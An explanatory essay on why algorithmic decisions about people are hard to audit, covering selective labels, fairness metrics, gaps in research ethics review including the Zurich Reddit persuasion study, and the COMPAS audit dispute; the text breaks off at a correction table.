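# Why algorithmic decisions about people are hard to audit

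## What a reviewer checks in a study, and what is missing when an algorithm decides

Algorithmic decision systems are computer programs that help organisations decide how to treat individual people. Employers use them to choose whom to interview, banks to approve loans, welfare offices to pick claimants to investigate for fraud, hospitals to select patients for extra care, and courts to decide whom to release before trial. Most use a statistical model built from records of earlier cases. Often one firm, the vendor, supplies the system, and another organisation, the deployer, uses it.

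An audit is a structured test of such a system against a stated standard, such as a discrimination law or the vendor's own claims about accuracy. The system's owner, a hired party, or an outsider such as a journalist or a regulator can run it. Audits vary widely in how much work they involve. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes a bias audit from a regulatory inspection. A bias audit tests one narrow hypothesis by comparing a system's inputs with its outputs, while a regulatory inspection covers the whole system and needs the deployer's cooperation.

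### From past records to a decision

A model's builder starts with training data, the past records from which the model learns its rule. Each record lists a person's features, such as income, age and number of earlier loans, along with the target variable, the recorded quantity that the builder wants to predict. A fitting procedure searches for the rule that most closely reproduces the target from the features across all the records. The rule then produces a score for a new person whose outcome is not yet known. The score is often a number between 0 and 1 that users read as a probability.

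*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data on 59,593 applications to Monedo, a firm that made small loans in Spain. The target variable recorded whether a borrower had fallen behind for at least three consecutive months, so a borrower who was two months late counted as good. Somebody chose that definition, and a different one would have produced a different model. The data included 2,409 features for each application. Such long lists are typical. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widespread view among model builders that they should use all the data they have, because the fitting procedure will discard whatever does not help.

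A risk score leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold. If a lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 10%, an applicant at 9% gets the loan and one at 11% does not. If the lender lowers the threshold to 8%, it refuses both, even though the model is unchanged. The right threshold depends on whom each kind of error harms, and how badly. Staff may also override the result, which is why the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four UK regulators, treats the whole decision process, including the algorithm, as the regulator's concern.

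### The three checks

A referee who reviews an ordinary study for a journal can ask who was in the sample, whether the analysis suits the question, and whether the data are sound. Each check relies on a document. (Research ethics committees, which review research on people before it starts, have a limited remit and seldom see decision systems at all.)

| Check | Document in an ordinary study | What an outsider finds with a proprietary model |
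|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias: who was sampled | Sampling frame | Records of whoever earlier decisions let through |
| Analytic appropriateness: whether the analysis suits the question | Analysis plan | The vendor's unpublished choice of target, method and threshold |
| Dataset robustness: whether the data are accurate, complete and stable | Data dictionary with missing-data counts | Fields and codes that staff designed for another purpose |

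A sampling frame is the list of people from which researchers drew their sample. A referee can use it to see that a study of back pain recruited only at a hospital clinic, so its findings cannot be generalised to people who never went to a doctor. Training data seldom have a frame, because they are records an organisation kept in the course of its work rather than a sample someone drew. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that in child welfare, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear in the data only for families whom staff had already selected for investigation.

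An analysis plan states which outcome the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. Vendors keep the equivalent choices for a proprietary model private, and a bad choice can go unnoticed for years. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recall that around 2017 Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". That amplified emotional content, and the company's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Facebook's formula ranked posts, but outsiders can see no more of the weights in a vendor's model for ranking people. Even a well-built model can predict the wrong thing if its target is a stand-in for what its users care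 about. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show who was re-arrested, which also depends on where police patrol.

A study's data dictionary defines every variable and gives the number of missing values. For health data, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of expert recommendations, also calls for a record of who decided on each label, how they produced it, and whether it relies on a proxy, such as the cost of care in place of the need for it. In a database kept for billing or casework, a blank field may mean "no", "not asked" or "lost". A variable's meaning can also change over time, for example when a lender changes its data supplier.

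*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) shows how much depends on such details. It reproduces a 2013 study of a German bank's loan applications. Three of the original team's rules for preparing the data could not be inferred from the published text. Bücker recovered them from the team's old scripts and also found two errors: a mistake in recoding age, and a duration variable whose categories differed between the files on accepted and rejected applicants. Neither error changed the conclusions. But Bücker co-wrote the original study and had the scripts, an advantage that outside auditors of a commercial system do not have.

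### Selective labels

A common sampling problem in decisions about people is that outcomes are known only for those who were approved. If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of those borrowers default, its records show a default rate of 5%. Nobody knows how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted. If 15% would have, that adds 60 defaults, and the rate among all applicants is 90 in 1,000, or 9%.

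Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge released that defendant. The literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same problem in medical testing, hiring, policing and financial auditing.

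The 15% in the example is an assumption. The records alone are consistent with any default rate across all 1,000 applicants from 3%, if none of those refused would have defaulted, to 43%, if all of them would. To narrow that range, a reviewer needs to know how the lender chose whom to approve. Suppose it sorted the applicants into two grades of 500, approved everyone in the upper grade, and approved 100 from the lower grade by lottery. Fifteen borrowers from the upper grade default (3%), as do 15 of the 100 from the lower grade (15%). Because the lottery made those 100 a fair sample of their grade, the best estimate for the 400 refused is also 15%, which gives a rate of 9% for all applicants.

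Now suppose that a loan officer picked the 100 after talking to the applicants, and the numbers on file are the same. The officer presumably chose the people who seemed safest, so the refused applicants would have done worse than 15%, but the file doesn't show how much worse. An outsider who doesn't know the approval rule can't tell which situation produced the numbers, and so can't correct the 5%. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a consultant to a microlending company where loan officers made the decisions. Loan officers may rely on "intangibles" that nobody writes down.

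The gap can be large in practice. When the lender Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused, 66% of the loans went bad, compared with 39% of those it had accepted in the usual way. Few outsiders will see such figures, because only the lender can run the experiment, and it pays for the losses. The same error affects tests of the model. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the estimated default rate among people a model would choose was about 1.4% when the model was tested on previously accepted applicants, and about 21% when it was tested on a representative sample of applicants.

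Even all of the lender's records may not be enough to correct for the applicants it refused. The German bank had 9,780 applications, 4,000 acceptances and 169 defaults. Without a random sample, statisticians can still make the correction if they find a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no separate effect on the approval decision. Bücker tested all 13 characteristics on file and found none that met both conditions. Months at the current address had almost no bearing on either approval or repayment. The credit bureau score did predict repayment, but the bank had used it to approve people. This is to be expected, since a lender that selects well uses whatever predicts default. Among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the data were consistent with a good risk having anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times the odds of approval of a bad one, and Bücker does not vouch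 for the statistical coverage of even that range.

Knowing the rule does not solve the problem when the rule is a hard cut-off. At Lending Club, an American online lender that Bücker also examined, the lowest credit score among loans funded in 2014 was 662, and 66% of the declined applications fell below it. No one with a score that low got a loan, so there are no comparable borrowers to learn from.

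### Selection rates and error rates

Some statistics remain usable despite selective labels. One is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If an employer invites 100 of 200 male applicants to interview (50%) and 35 of 100 female applicants (35%), the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If the employer invited 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but a gap of three people could easily be due to chance. An audit may therefore use a stricter test and report adverse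 impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flagged. In the lending example, the predicted outcome is default and a flag means refusal, so calculating the rate also requires knowing how many refused applicants would have repaid. Of the 1,000 applicants, 910 would have repaid: 570 who got a loan and 340 of the 400 who did not. The false positive rate is therefore 340 / 910, or 37%. But the lender's file identifies only the 570 who repaid, and the lender refused none of them, so a calculation from the file would give zero.

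*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that selection rates can be computed from decisions and group membership alone, so an auditor can calculate an impact ratio without knowing outcomes. Comparing error rates requires outcomes that may not exist. D'Amour observes that bad loans hurt the lender, who can see them, whereas wrongful refusals mainly hurt applicants and go unobserved. An impact ratio can show that a lender refuses one group more often, but not how many of the people refused would have repaid.

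### Four sources of opacity

People call these systems opaque for at least four different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The most familiar obstacle is deliberate secrecy. Firms guard the details of how they build a model because competitors could copy them, and Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) report in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that AI companies are becoming less open about their data and designs. The law often protects this secrecy. For example, California's privacy statute says its section on risk assessments does not require a business to divulge trade secrets. But the information exists, and a court, a regulator or a customer drafting a contract can demand it.

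Even an organisation that is willing to have its algorithm audited must follow legal limits on sharing personal data. A hospital cannot simply post its patients' files so that researchers can check a risk score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* explains that US freedom-of-information law exempts personnel and medical files as well as trade secrets, so a public agency may refuse a request on either ground. The ground matters to an auditor because a secure research room, where approved people can analyse records but not remove them, may resolve a privacy objection but not a trade-secret claim.

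A complex model can be hard to interpret even with full access to it. Kozodoi and colleagues had full access to the scoring models they built but could not read off how each feature affected the result, because the method they used has no simple list of weights. They instead fitted a linear formula to a model's predictions and examined that formula, which only approximates how the model works.

The hardest information for an auditor to get is what was never recorded. No order can produce the repayment history of someone who never got a loan, or a loan officer's unwritten impression. Group membership is often missing too. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its rules do not let auditors guess a candidate's race or sex. Cen and Alur infer that candidates who did not report them are left out of the corresponding calculation. The only remedy is to collect new data,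 as Monedo did when it approved some applicants at random.

### What auditors can get at, and the paired test

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model itself, including its internal values, and grey-box access gives a partial view of the inside. Access to documents and data is separate. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls it "outside-the-box" access and includes in it the training data, the source code, records of method and the developer's own test results.

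The three checks depend mostly on this last kind of access. According to the comparison by Casper and colleagues, auditors can evaluate a system's data or methodology only if they have documents and data. White-box access does not supply these, since even a complete copy of a model contains no list of the people whose data it was trained on. But Cen and Alur stress that the same training data can produce many models that behave differently, so an auditor who has read all the documents must still test the model in use. Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. The access auditors get tends to depend on whether they work inside the organization. In the survey by Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, while outside researchers and civil society groups have black-box access.

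Because outsiders have so little information, they often use the paired test, in which two applications differ in one trait and match in everything else. Social scientists developed it to study human decision-makers, sending employers identical job applications under different names. Suppose an auditor submits 200 such pairs to a hiring tool, each with a man's name on one application and a woman's on the other. In 30 pairs only the man gets an interview, in 5 only the woman does, and in the other 165 both get the same result. Since only the name differed, the name, or what the tool infers from it, accounts for the imbalance. The auditor needs neither training data nor outcomes, because the test measures how the tool treats two people who are alike on paper.

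The test can establish only that, and not whether the score predicts good work or whether the vendor chose a sensible target. A tool that ignores names may still mark down applicants for employment gaps, which more women than men have, and a test that changes only the name will miss this. Finding no bias by sex leaves race and age untested, as the Ada Lovelace Institute warns about bias audits generally. A developer who knows the test cases in advance can adjust the system to pass them. The auditor must also be able to submit invented people. A public job site may accept them, but a court or a welfare office scores only the cases its own staff enter.

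## Why research ethics committees rarely see these systems

An outsider can run a paired test only once a system is in use. A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reads a written plan in advance. It could in principle catch a badly chosen target variable or a skewed sample before the system scores anyone, but it rarely sees the plans for these systems.

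### What a committee looks at

US research ethics committees work under a regulation called the Common Rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) dates it to 1991, when 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted the policy of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). These agencies revised it heavily in 2017. The current text, in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires a committee to have at least five members, including one with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly non-scientific concerns, and one with no other tie to the institution. Committees can approve a study, demand changes or reject it.

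Committee members first check that the researchers keep risk as low as a sound design allows, and that the risk is reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge. The design matters because a study that cannot answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing. Members then consider consent. Researchers must explain the purpose, procedures and risks, and participants must agree. A committee can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm anyone's rights, and the research would be impracticable without it.

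These criteria only partly overlap with the three checks. The Common Rule requires equitable selection of subjects, with special care for groups such as prisoners and poor people, but an equitable sample can still be unrepresentative. The rule also requires a sound design, which gives committee members a reason to question the analysis. The criteria on data cover participants' safety, privacy and confidentiality, but none requires the records to be accurate or complete, so a committee could approve a study of a hospital's billing database without anyone asking what a blank field means.

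### How a scoring model avoids review

Suppose a company uses the records of past borrowers to build a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The company can avoid ethics review at several points.

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't cover research that a company pays for itself. The 2017 revision (*Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, Federal Register) did not extend the rule even to clinical trials without federal funding, although the Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for studies of the medical products it regulates. Universities often go further than the law requires. According to Data & Society's *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data* (2015), most institutions that regularly receive federal money send all their researchers' proposals to an institutional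 review board. The same model for predicting loan defaults might therefore need review at a university but not at a bank.

The work must also count as research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A bank that scores its applicants is doing business, not research, however much the scores affect them. Building the model is harder to classify. *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), by the health secretary's advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP), accepts that developers may fall outside the definition if they will only ever apply the model to the dataset they built it on. But it compares a tool meant for use on new people to a diagnostic test, and argues that the two deserve the same oversight. This is advice, and the definition has not changed. The definition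 also excludes records that a criminal justice agency collects and analyses solely for legally authorised criminal justice purposes. This exclusion probably covers much of a court's own work on risk scores.

The Common Rule covers research only if it involves a human subject, meaning a living person whom the researcher interacts with or intervenes on to get information, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows the person's identity or can readily find it out. If the bank removes names and account numbers before handing over its files, a study of thousands of borrowers may legally involve no human subjects.

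Some work with identifiable records is exempt too. Researchers may use publicly available data, and they may use private files if they record nothing that identifies anyone and do not contact or re-identify people. Health information is exempt when HIPAA, the US health privacy law, already regulates its use for research or for running a health service. Federal projects that study public benefit programmes, including the procedures for obtaining benefits, are also exempt if the agency lists them on a public website. SACHRP concluded that only a subset of AI studies would still need review. Boards would probably class those as minimal risk, use a shortened review that one member can handle, and waive consent.

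In *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016), Metcalf and Crawford object to the assumption behind these exemptions that risk depends on how researchers obtain data, not on what they do with it afterwards. They describe a study in Brazil that matched a financial institution's records with Twitter profiles and found that people with similar access to credit clustered together socially. A lender could use that result to judge applicants by their friends, even though each tweet was harmless when posted. Removing names also protects people less than it seems to. In 2013, New York's taxi regulator released data on 173 million rides with the drivers' licence numbers disguised, but outsiders soon reversed the disguise and could work out any driver's annual income. Metcalf and Crawford were criticising a draft of the revised rule that would have put most research on public data in a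 new "excluded" category, with no review. The final version dropped that category but kept the exemption for public data.

The last obstacle applies even to a study that gets a full review. Under the Common Rule, committees should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Members may weigh the risk that a past borrower's file leaks, but not the risk that the finished model will refuse loans to people who would have repaid. Those people are mostly not in the training data, so they are not the study's subjects. The same goes for a patient who misses out on extra care because a hospital's risk score ranks people by cost. SACHRP notes that committees can count benefits to society at large but not harms to it.

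I think this limit is more serious than the exemptions. Even if legislators required committees to review every scoring model, under the present criteria the committees would still protect the people whose records trained the model rather than the people it scores.

### Facebook's experiment on users' moods

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users. It showed some of them fewer posts containing positive words and others fewer containing negative words, and removed posts at random from the feeds of comparison groups. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. When a scientific journal published the results in 2014, many readers were angry that nobody had asked the users for permission.

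One of the authors, Jeff Hancock, worked at Cornell University, whose IRB approved his part. According to the journal's editor, as reported by Metcalf and Crawford, it did so because the dataset already existed when Facebook invited Hancock to join the analysis. On that view, only Facebook had intervened in people's lives. As a private company it needed no approval, and there is no sign that it sought an independent review. *Ethics review of big data research* (Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues, 2021) gives a slightly different explanation: the data counted as non-identifiable, the researchers had no direct contact with users, and privately funded work is not subject to the same rules. On either account, the company carried out the intervention and the university reviewed only the analysis, so no committee judged the experiment as a whole.

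Cornell's board could have made one of the three checks, analytic appropriateness, from a description of the analysis. It could have asked whether counting emotional words in someone's posts measures that person's mood. A user who has just read several gloomy posts may hold back a cheerful one out of tact, and the count would record this as a change of mood. To check the sample or the data, the board would have needed Facebook's user lists and logs. But the board only had to decide whether Hancock's role counted as research on human subjects, which required none of these checks.

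### Google and Ascension's patient records

In November 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* and then the *Guardian* reported on Project Nightingale, under which Google stored and processed patient records for Ascension, one of the largest US healthcare providers. *Google's Project Nightingale highlights the necessity of data science ethics review* (Schneble, Elger and Shaw, 2020) summarises the press reports. The project covered up to 50 million people. Ascension did not anonymise the records, and nobody told the patients or their doctors. The head of Google Health replied that the employees involved had taken medical ethics training and had Ascension's approval.

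Schneble and colleagues conclude that the project broke no health data law. HIPAA lets a hospital pass records to a "business associate" for processing or quality improvement. Using identifiable health records for research generally requires each patient's authorisation, or a waiver from an IRB or an equivalent privacy board, according to the Congressional Research Service. Handling records as a service to the hospital requires neither, so how the parties described the work mattered a great deal.

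A committee could not have made any of the three checks, because it had no research application to read. If the companies had applied for a waiver, the committee could probably have learned whose records Google was receiving and asked how Ascension's patients differed from other Americans. It could have judged the analysis only if Google had said what it planned to predict. It could not have known whether the records were sound without access to the database.

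### AI-written comments on Reddit

In a 2025 controversy at the University of Zurich, an ethics committee had seen the plan in advance. The researchers wanted to know whether AI-written arguments could change people's minds on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. Over several months they posted more than 1,700 comments from accounts that posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the team told the moderators only after the experiment ended.

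The university later disclosed that in 2024 a faculty ethics committee had considered the study exceptionally challenging and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force, and the researchers remained responsible for the project. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also changed the experiment without going back to the committee. They had planned to use arguments that appealed to general values, but switched to arguments tailored to each user's age, sex and politics, which a language model guessed from the user's earlier posts. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university said the committee would review such studies more strictly.

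This committee could have made two of the checks by reading the plan. It could have questioned the sampling, because people who visit a forum to have their minds changed are unlikely to resemble the general public. It could also have questioned the analysis, because a delta records that a user chose to reward a comment, which may not mean a lasting change of opinion. The data did not yet exist, so the committee could only have asked how the team would handle deleted posts, or other users who were bots. Better checks would not have prevented the deception, because the committee had already objected to that part of the plan, which later caused the outcry, and had no power to stop it.

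### What committees lack

All three episodes involved something that at least resembled a research project, but deployed systems often don't. Ferretti and colleagues mention that Facebook was using people's posts to predict which users were at risk of suicide. The company could make this judgement about individuals' health without enrolling anyone in a study.

Ferretti and colleagues separate why data-driven projects bypass committees from why committees might review them poorly. Many committees lack members who understand machine learning or can tell whether people could be re-identified from anonymised data. An outside expert can help, but may work in the same field as the applicant. Members are often unpaid volunteers with too many applications to read, and different committees reach different verdicts on similar studies. Committees also review a project once, before it begins, when the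 team may not yet know which model it will use or what it will find in the data. The paper draws these points from earlier literature and does not measure how common each problem is.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) reached similar conclusions from a literature review, eight interviews, and workshops with 42 members of public and private research institutions. It attributes part of the difficulty to principles that committees inherited from medicine. These were designed for a doctor and a patient who meet, and they fit poorly when a researcher downloads the records of a million strangers. Committees also review how a team will carry out its research, but not what others may do with the result. The report lists controversial projects that passed institutional review, including image-recognition tools whose makers claimed to identify gay people or criminals from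 pictures.

Some companies run their own ethics committees. The institute found that corporate labs tend to have more resources than universities, but many keep their committees' procedures and decisions private to protect trade secrets, and they require outside experts to sign strict non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders without access to a model therefore usually cannot see its ethics review.

Committees that want to do better have had little guidance. In *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review*, Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2020) searched for guidelines on the ethics of health-related big data and found 49 documents, only 16 of which addressed ethics committees directly. Every document mentioned privacy, but algorithmic bias came up much less often. A committee relying on this guidance would have learned more about keeping records confidential than about whether a model built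 on them treats people fairly.

### The case against more review

Many researchers think committees already do too much, and some of their examples are hard to dismiss. Metcalf and Crawford recount a study of a simple checklist for doctors inserting catheters in intensive care. The checklist saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months, but the team faced penalties because federal officials considered the work research and the team had not obtained consent from every patient and practitioner. A hospital that introduced an untested checklist as a routine change would not have faced these penalties.

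The legal scholar Michelle Meyer made a related argument in defence of Facebook. She argues that people scrutinise the change an experiment introduces but overlook the state of affairs before it, which she calls the "A/B illusion". Facebook's ordinary feed already affected what people read, and nobody had approved that either. If experiments need permission and untested products don't, a company has a reason to stop experimenting, or at least to stop publishing its results. Metcalf and Crawford accept that the line between research and practice makes little sense for firms that constantly adjust their products, but conclude that data scientists need enforceable standards of their own if the public is to trust them.

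Ethics review can also obstruct auditors. Data & Society cites a 1979 argument about a field study of racial discrimination in housing, which held that requiring everyone's consent would have forced the researchers to warn the landlords and estate agents they were investigating. An academic who sends paired applications to human recruiters faces the same difficulty today, because the method relies on deception. But the employer can change how it screens applicants without asking any committee.

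A narrower objection is that ethics committees are the wrong bodies to judge effects on society. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of researchers and committee members at the University of Oxford. Participants worried that committees would treat every project involving AI as high risk, even one that used it only to turn findings into pictures. They also asked how a committee could compare the energy use of a cancer study with that of an art project, and found no guidance. The paper suggests that funders, committees that control access to databases, and bodies that approve new technologies may be better placed to consider wider effects.

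These objections are reasons not to give the present committees more work, but they leave open whether someone else should review downstream harm. Ferretti and colleagues want committees to review research on anonymised data and public-private partnerships, with the same procedures for companies as for universities. The US would have to change its law to treat both equally. If only universities adopted the proposal, their overloaded committees would get more applications, and academics would have a stronger incentive to let a company run the experiment and join only for the analysis, as happened at Cornell.

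### Reforms and new guidance

Stanford University worked around the Common Rule's bar on considering long-range effects by creating a separate body, the Ethics and Society Review, which SACHRP lists among possible tools for committees. Applicants to a participating grant programme write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines comments, sometimes over several rounds, and the money is released only when the process is complete.

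Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who created the review, evaluated its first year with a large AI grant programme and published the results in 2021. All the researchers they surveyed were willing to submit projects again, and 58% felt that the process had influenced their design. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the second figure was 37% to 77%. These are also the researchers' own opinions, which don't show that the finished projects did less harm. Still, one of the panel's most frequent concerns was how well datasets represented people. This is close to the sampling check, and the Common Rule's criteria don't require it. The panel's leverage comes from the grant, so the panel would have none over a company spending its own money.

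Oxford has tried to adapt its existing committees. It began a review of its procedures in 2023 and held the workshop in March 2024. When Kerasidou and colleagues published their account, Oxford was setting up a panel of specialist advisers and a register of AI studies, and considering whether to re-examine projects as they changed. Such a "rolling review" might have caught the Zurich team's switch to personalised arguments. The account gives no results yet.

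In September 2026 the World Health Organization published a report on ethics review of AI-related health research, with recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in their fourth version, address researchers, research organisations and funders. Both concern research, so they offer little to people scored by a bank or welfare office in its ordinary work.

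In the US, the Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable information at least every four years. In October 2022, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections said this re-examination was overdue. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open question for policymakers whether the rule adequately protects people when researchers reuse their identifiable records to develop AI.

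## The COMPAS risk score: an audit built from court records

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of scores that US courts, jails and prisons use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Ethics committees seldom see such tools. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published the best-known audit of COMPAS in May 2016 without seeing the formula.

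Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS in the 1990s. The full assessment has 137 items, some answered by the defendant and some taken from criminal records. They cover earlier arrests, drug use, schooling and how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. They do not cover race. Software combines some of the answers into a raw score, then compares it with the scores of a reference population to give a number from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects to descriptions of COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, saying that most items measure needs, such as treatment, and do not enter the risk score.

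In 2013 the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh examined 19 risk assessment methods and found that most had been validated in only one or two US studies, often by the people who had developed the tool. Shortly before publication, Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret.

### How ProPublica built its dataset

ProPublica could not submit invented defendants for a paired test, so it compared real defendants' scores with what those defendants did next. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it was a large county that used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and because Florida has strong open-records laws. A public records request to the sheriff's office produced the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters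 set aside assessments made for parole, probation and other purposes, which left 11,757 people.

The sheriff's file did not show who had reoffended, so the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, covering the period up to 1 April 2016, and added jail and prison records. They linked these records to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Misspelt names and wrong birth dates caused some false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found an error rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

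ProPublica then had to define reoffending. Northpointe's guide for practitioners said the score predicted a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, so ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years of the assessment as reoffending. It left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court hearing, and charges for crimes that predated the assessment. Time in custody posed a selective-labels problem, because a person in jail has little chance to be arrested again. ProPublica therefore included people with no new arrest only if it could follow them for two years outside custody.

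This left 7,214 people for the main comparison. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies paid more attention to those scores. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 45%. It had flagged 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, or 23%. The opposite error was more common for white defendants. COMPAS had rated 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of black reoffenders. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16% and 5%, but the ratio between them grew.

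Black defendants might have had higher scores because they were younger or had longer records. ProPublica checked this with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, ProPublica reported that black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, and 77% more likely to get one on a separate score for violent crime.

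### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe rejected the findings in a technical reply published later in 2016. ProPublica had calculated the share of people who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had flagged, while Northpointe calculated the share of flagged people who reoffended. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. By this measure, a flag indicated roughly the same risk for both groups, and if anything slightly understated it for black defendants.

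The company also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race, which was similar for black and white defendants. The published counts give accuracies of 64% and 67%, respectively. In a separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, two criminal justice academics and a court administrator concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

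### Why both sides could be right

The two sides were using different denominators, and simple arithmetic connects them. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

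FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those a tool flags reoffend (its PPV) and the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend (its TPR). In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Because only 60% of its flags are correct, it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 who do not, so the false positive rate is 17%, even though the PPV and TPR are the same as in the first group.

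If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that makes mistakes and catches some reoffenders cannot have the same positive predictive value (PPV), true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate for both. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and a team led by Jon Kleinberg independently proved versions of this result during the debate over COMPAS. In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If white defendants had reoffended at the same rate as black defendants, with their PPV and TPR unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%. The difference in reoffending rates therefore accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates. Much of the rest arises because COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones.

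Northpointe's measure is how often flagged defendants reoffend, which is what a judge looking at one wants to know. The chance of being wrongly flagged, ProPublica's measure, matters more to a defendant who would not reoffend. A county could equalise the false positive rates by requiring a higher score before flagging a black defendant, but the same score would then have different consequences depending on race. In *Reprogramming Fairness*, Humerick (2020) discusses this conflict as a question of affirmative action in sentencing.

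Both measures also rely on arrests. Suppose that 40% of each group commit a new crime, and that police catch 90% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records would show reoffending rates of 36% and 24%, and nobody could tell from those records alone that the true rates were equal. Northpointe's evidence that a flag meant the same for both groups is therefore evidence about arrests rather than about crimes committed. Similarly, some of ProPublica's false positives may have committed crimes without being caught.

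### Checking ProPublica's own audit

ProPublica published its data and code, so others could apply the three checks to its work. The most serious error was in the sample, and it took three years to find. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates on which defendants in the two-year dataset received their scores. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed people scored after the 2014 date who had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had.

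Removing those 998 people lowers the number of reoffenders in the dataset from 3,251 to 2,253 and the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes some of the disputed measures much more than others.

| Measure | Black: original | Black: corrected | White: original | White: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
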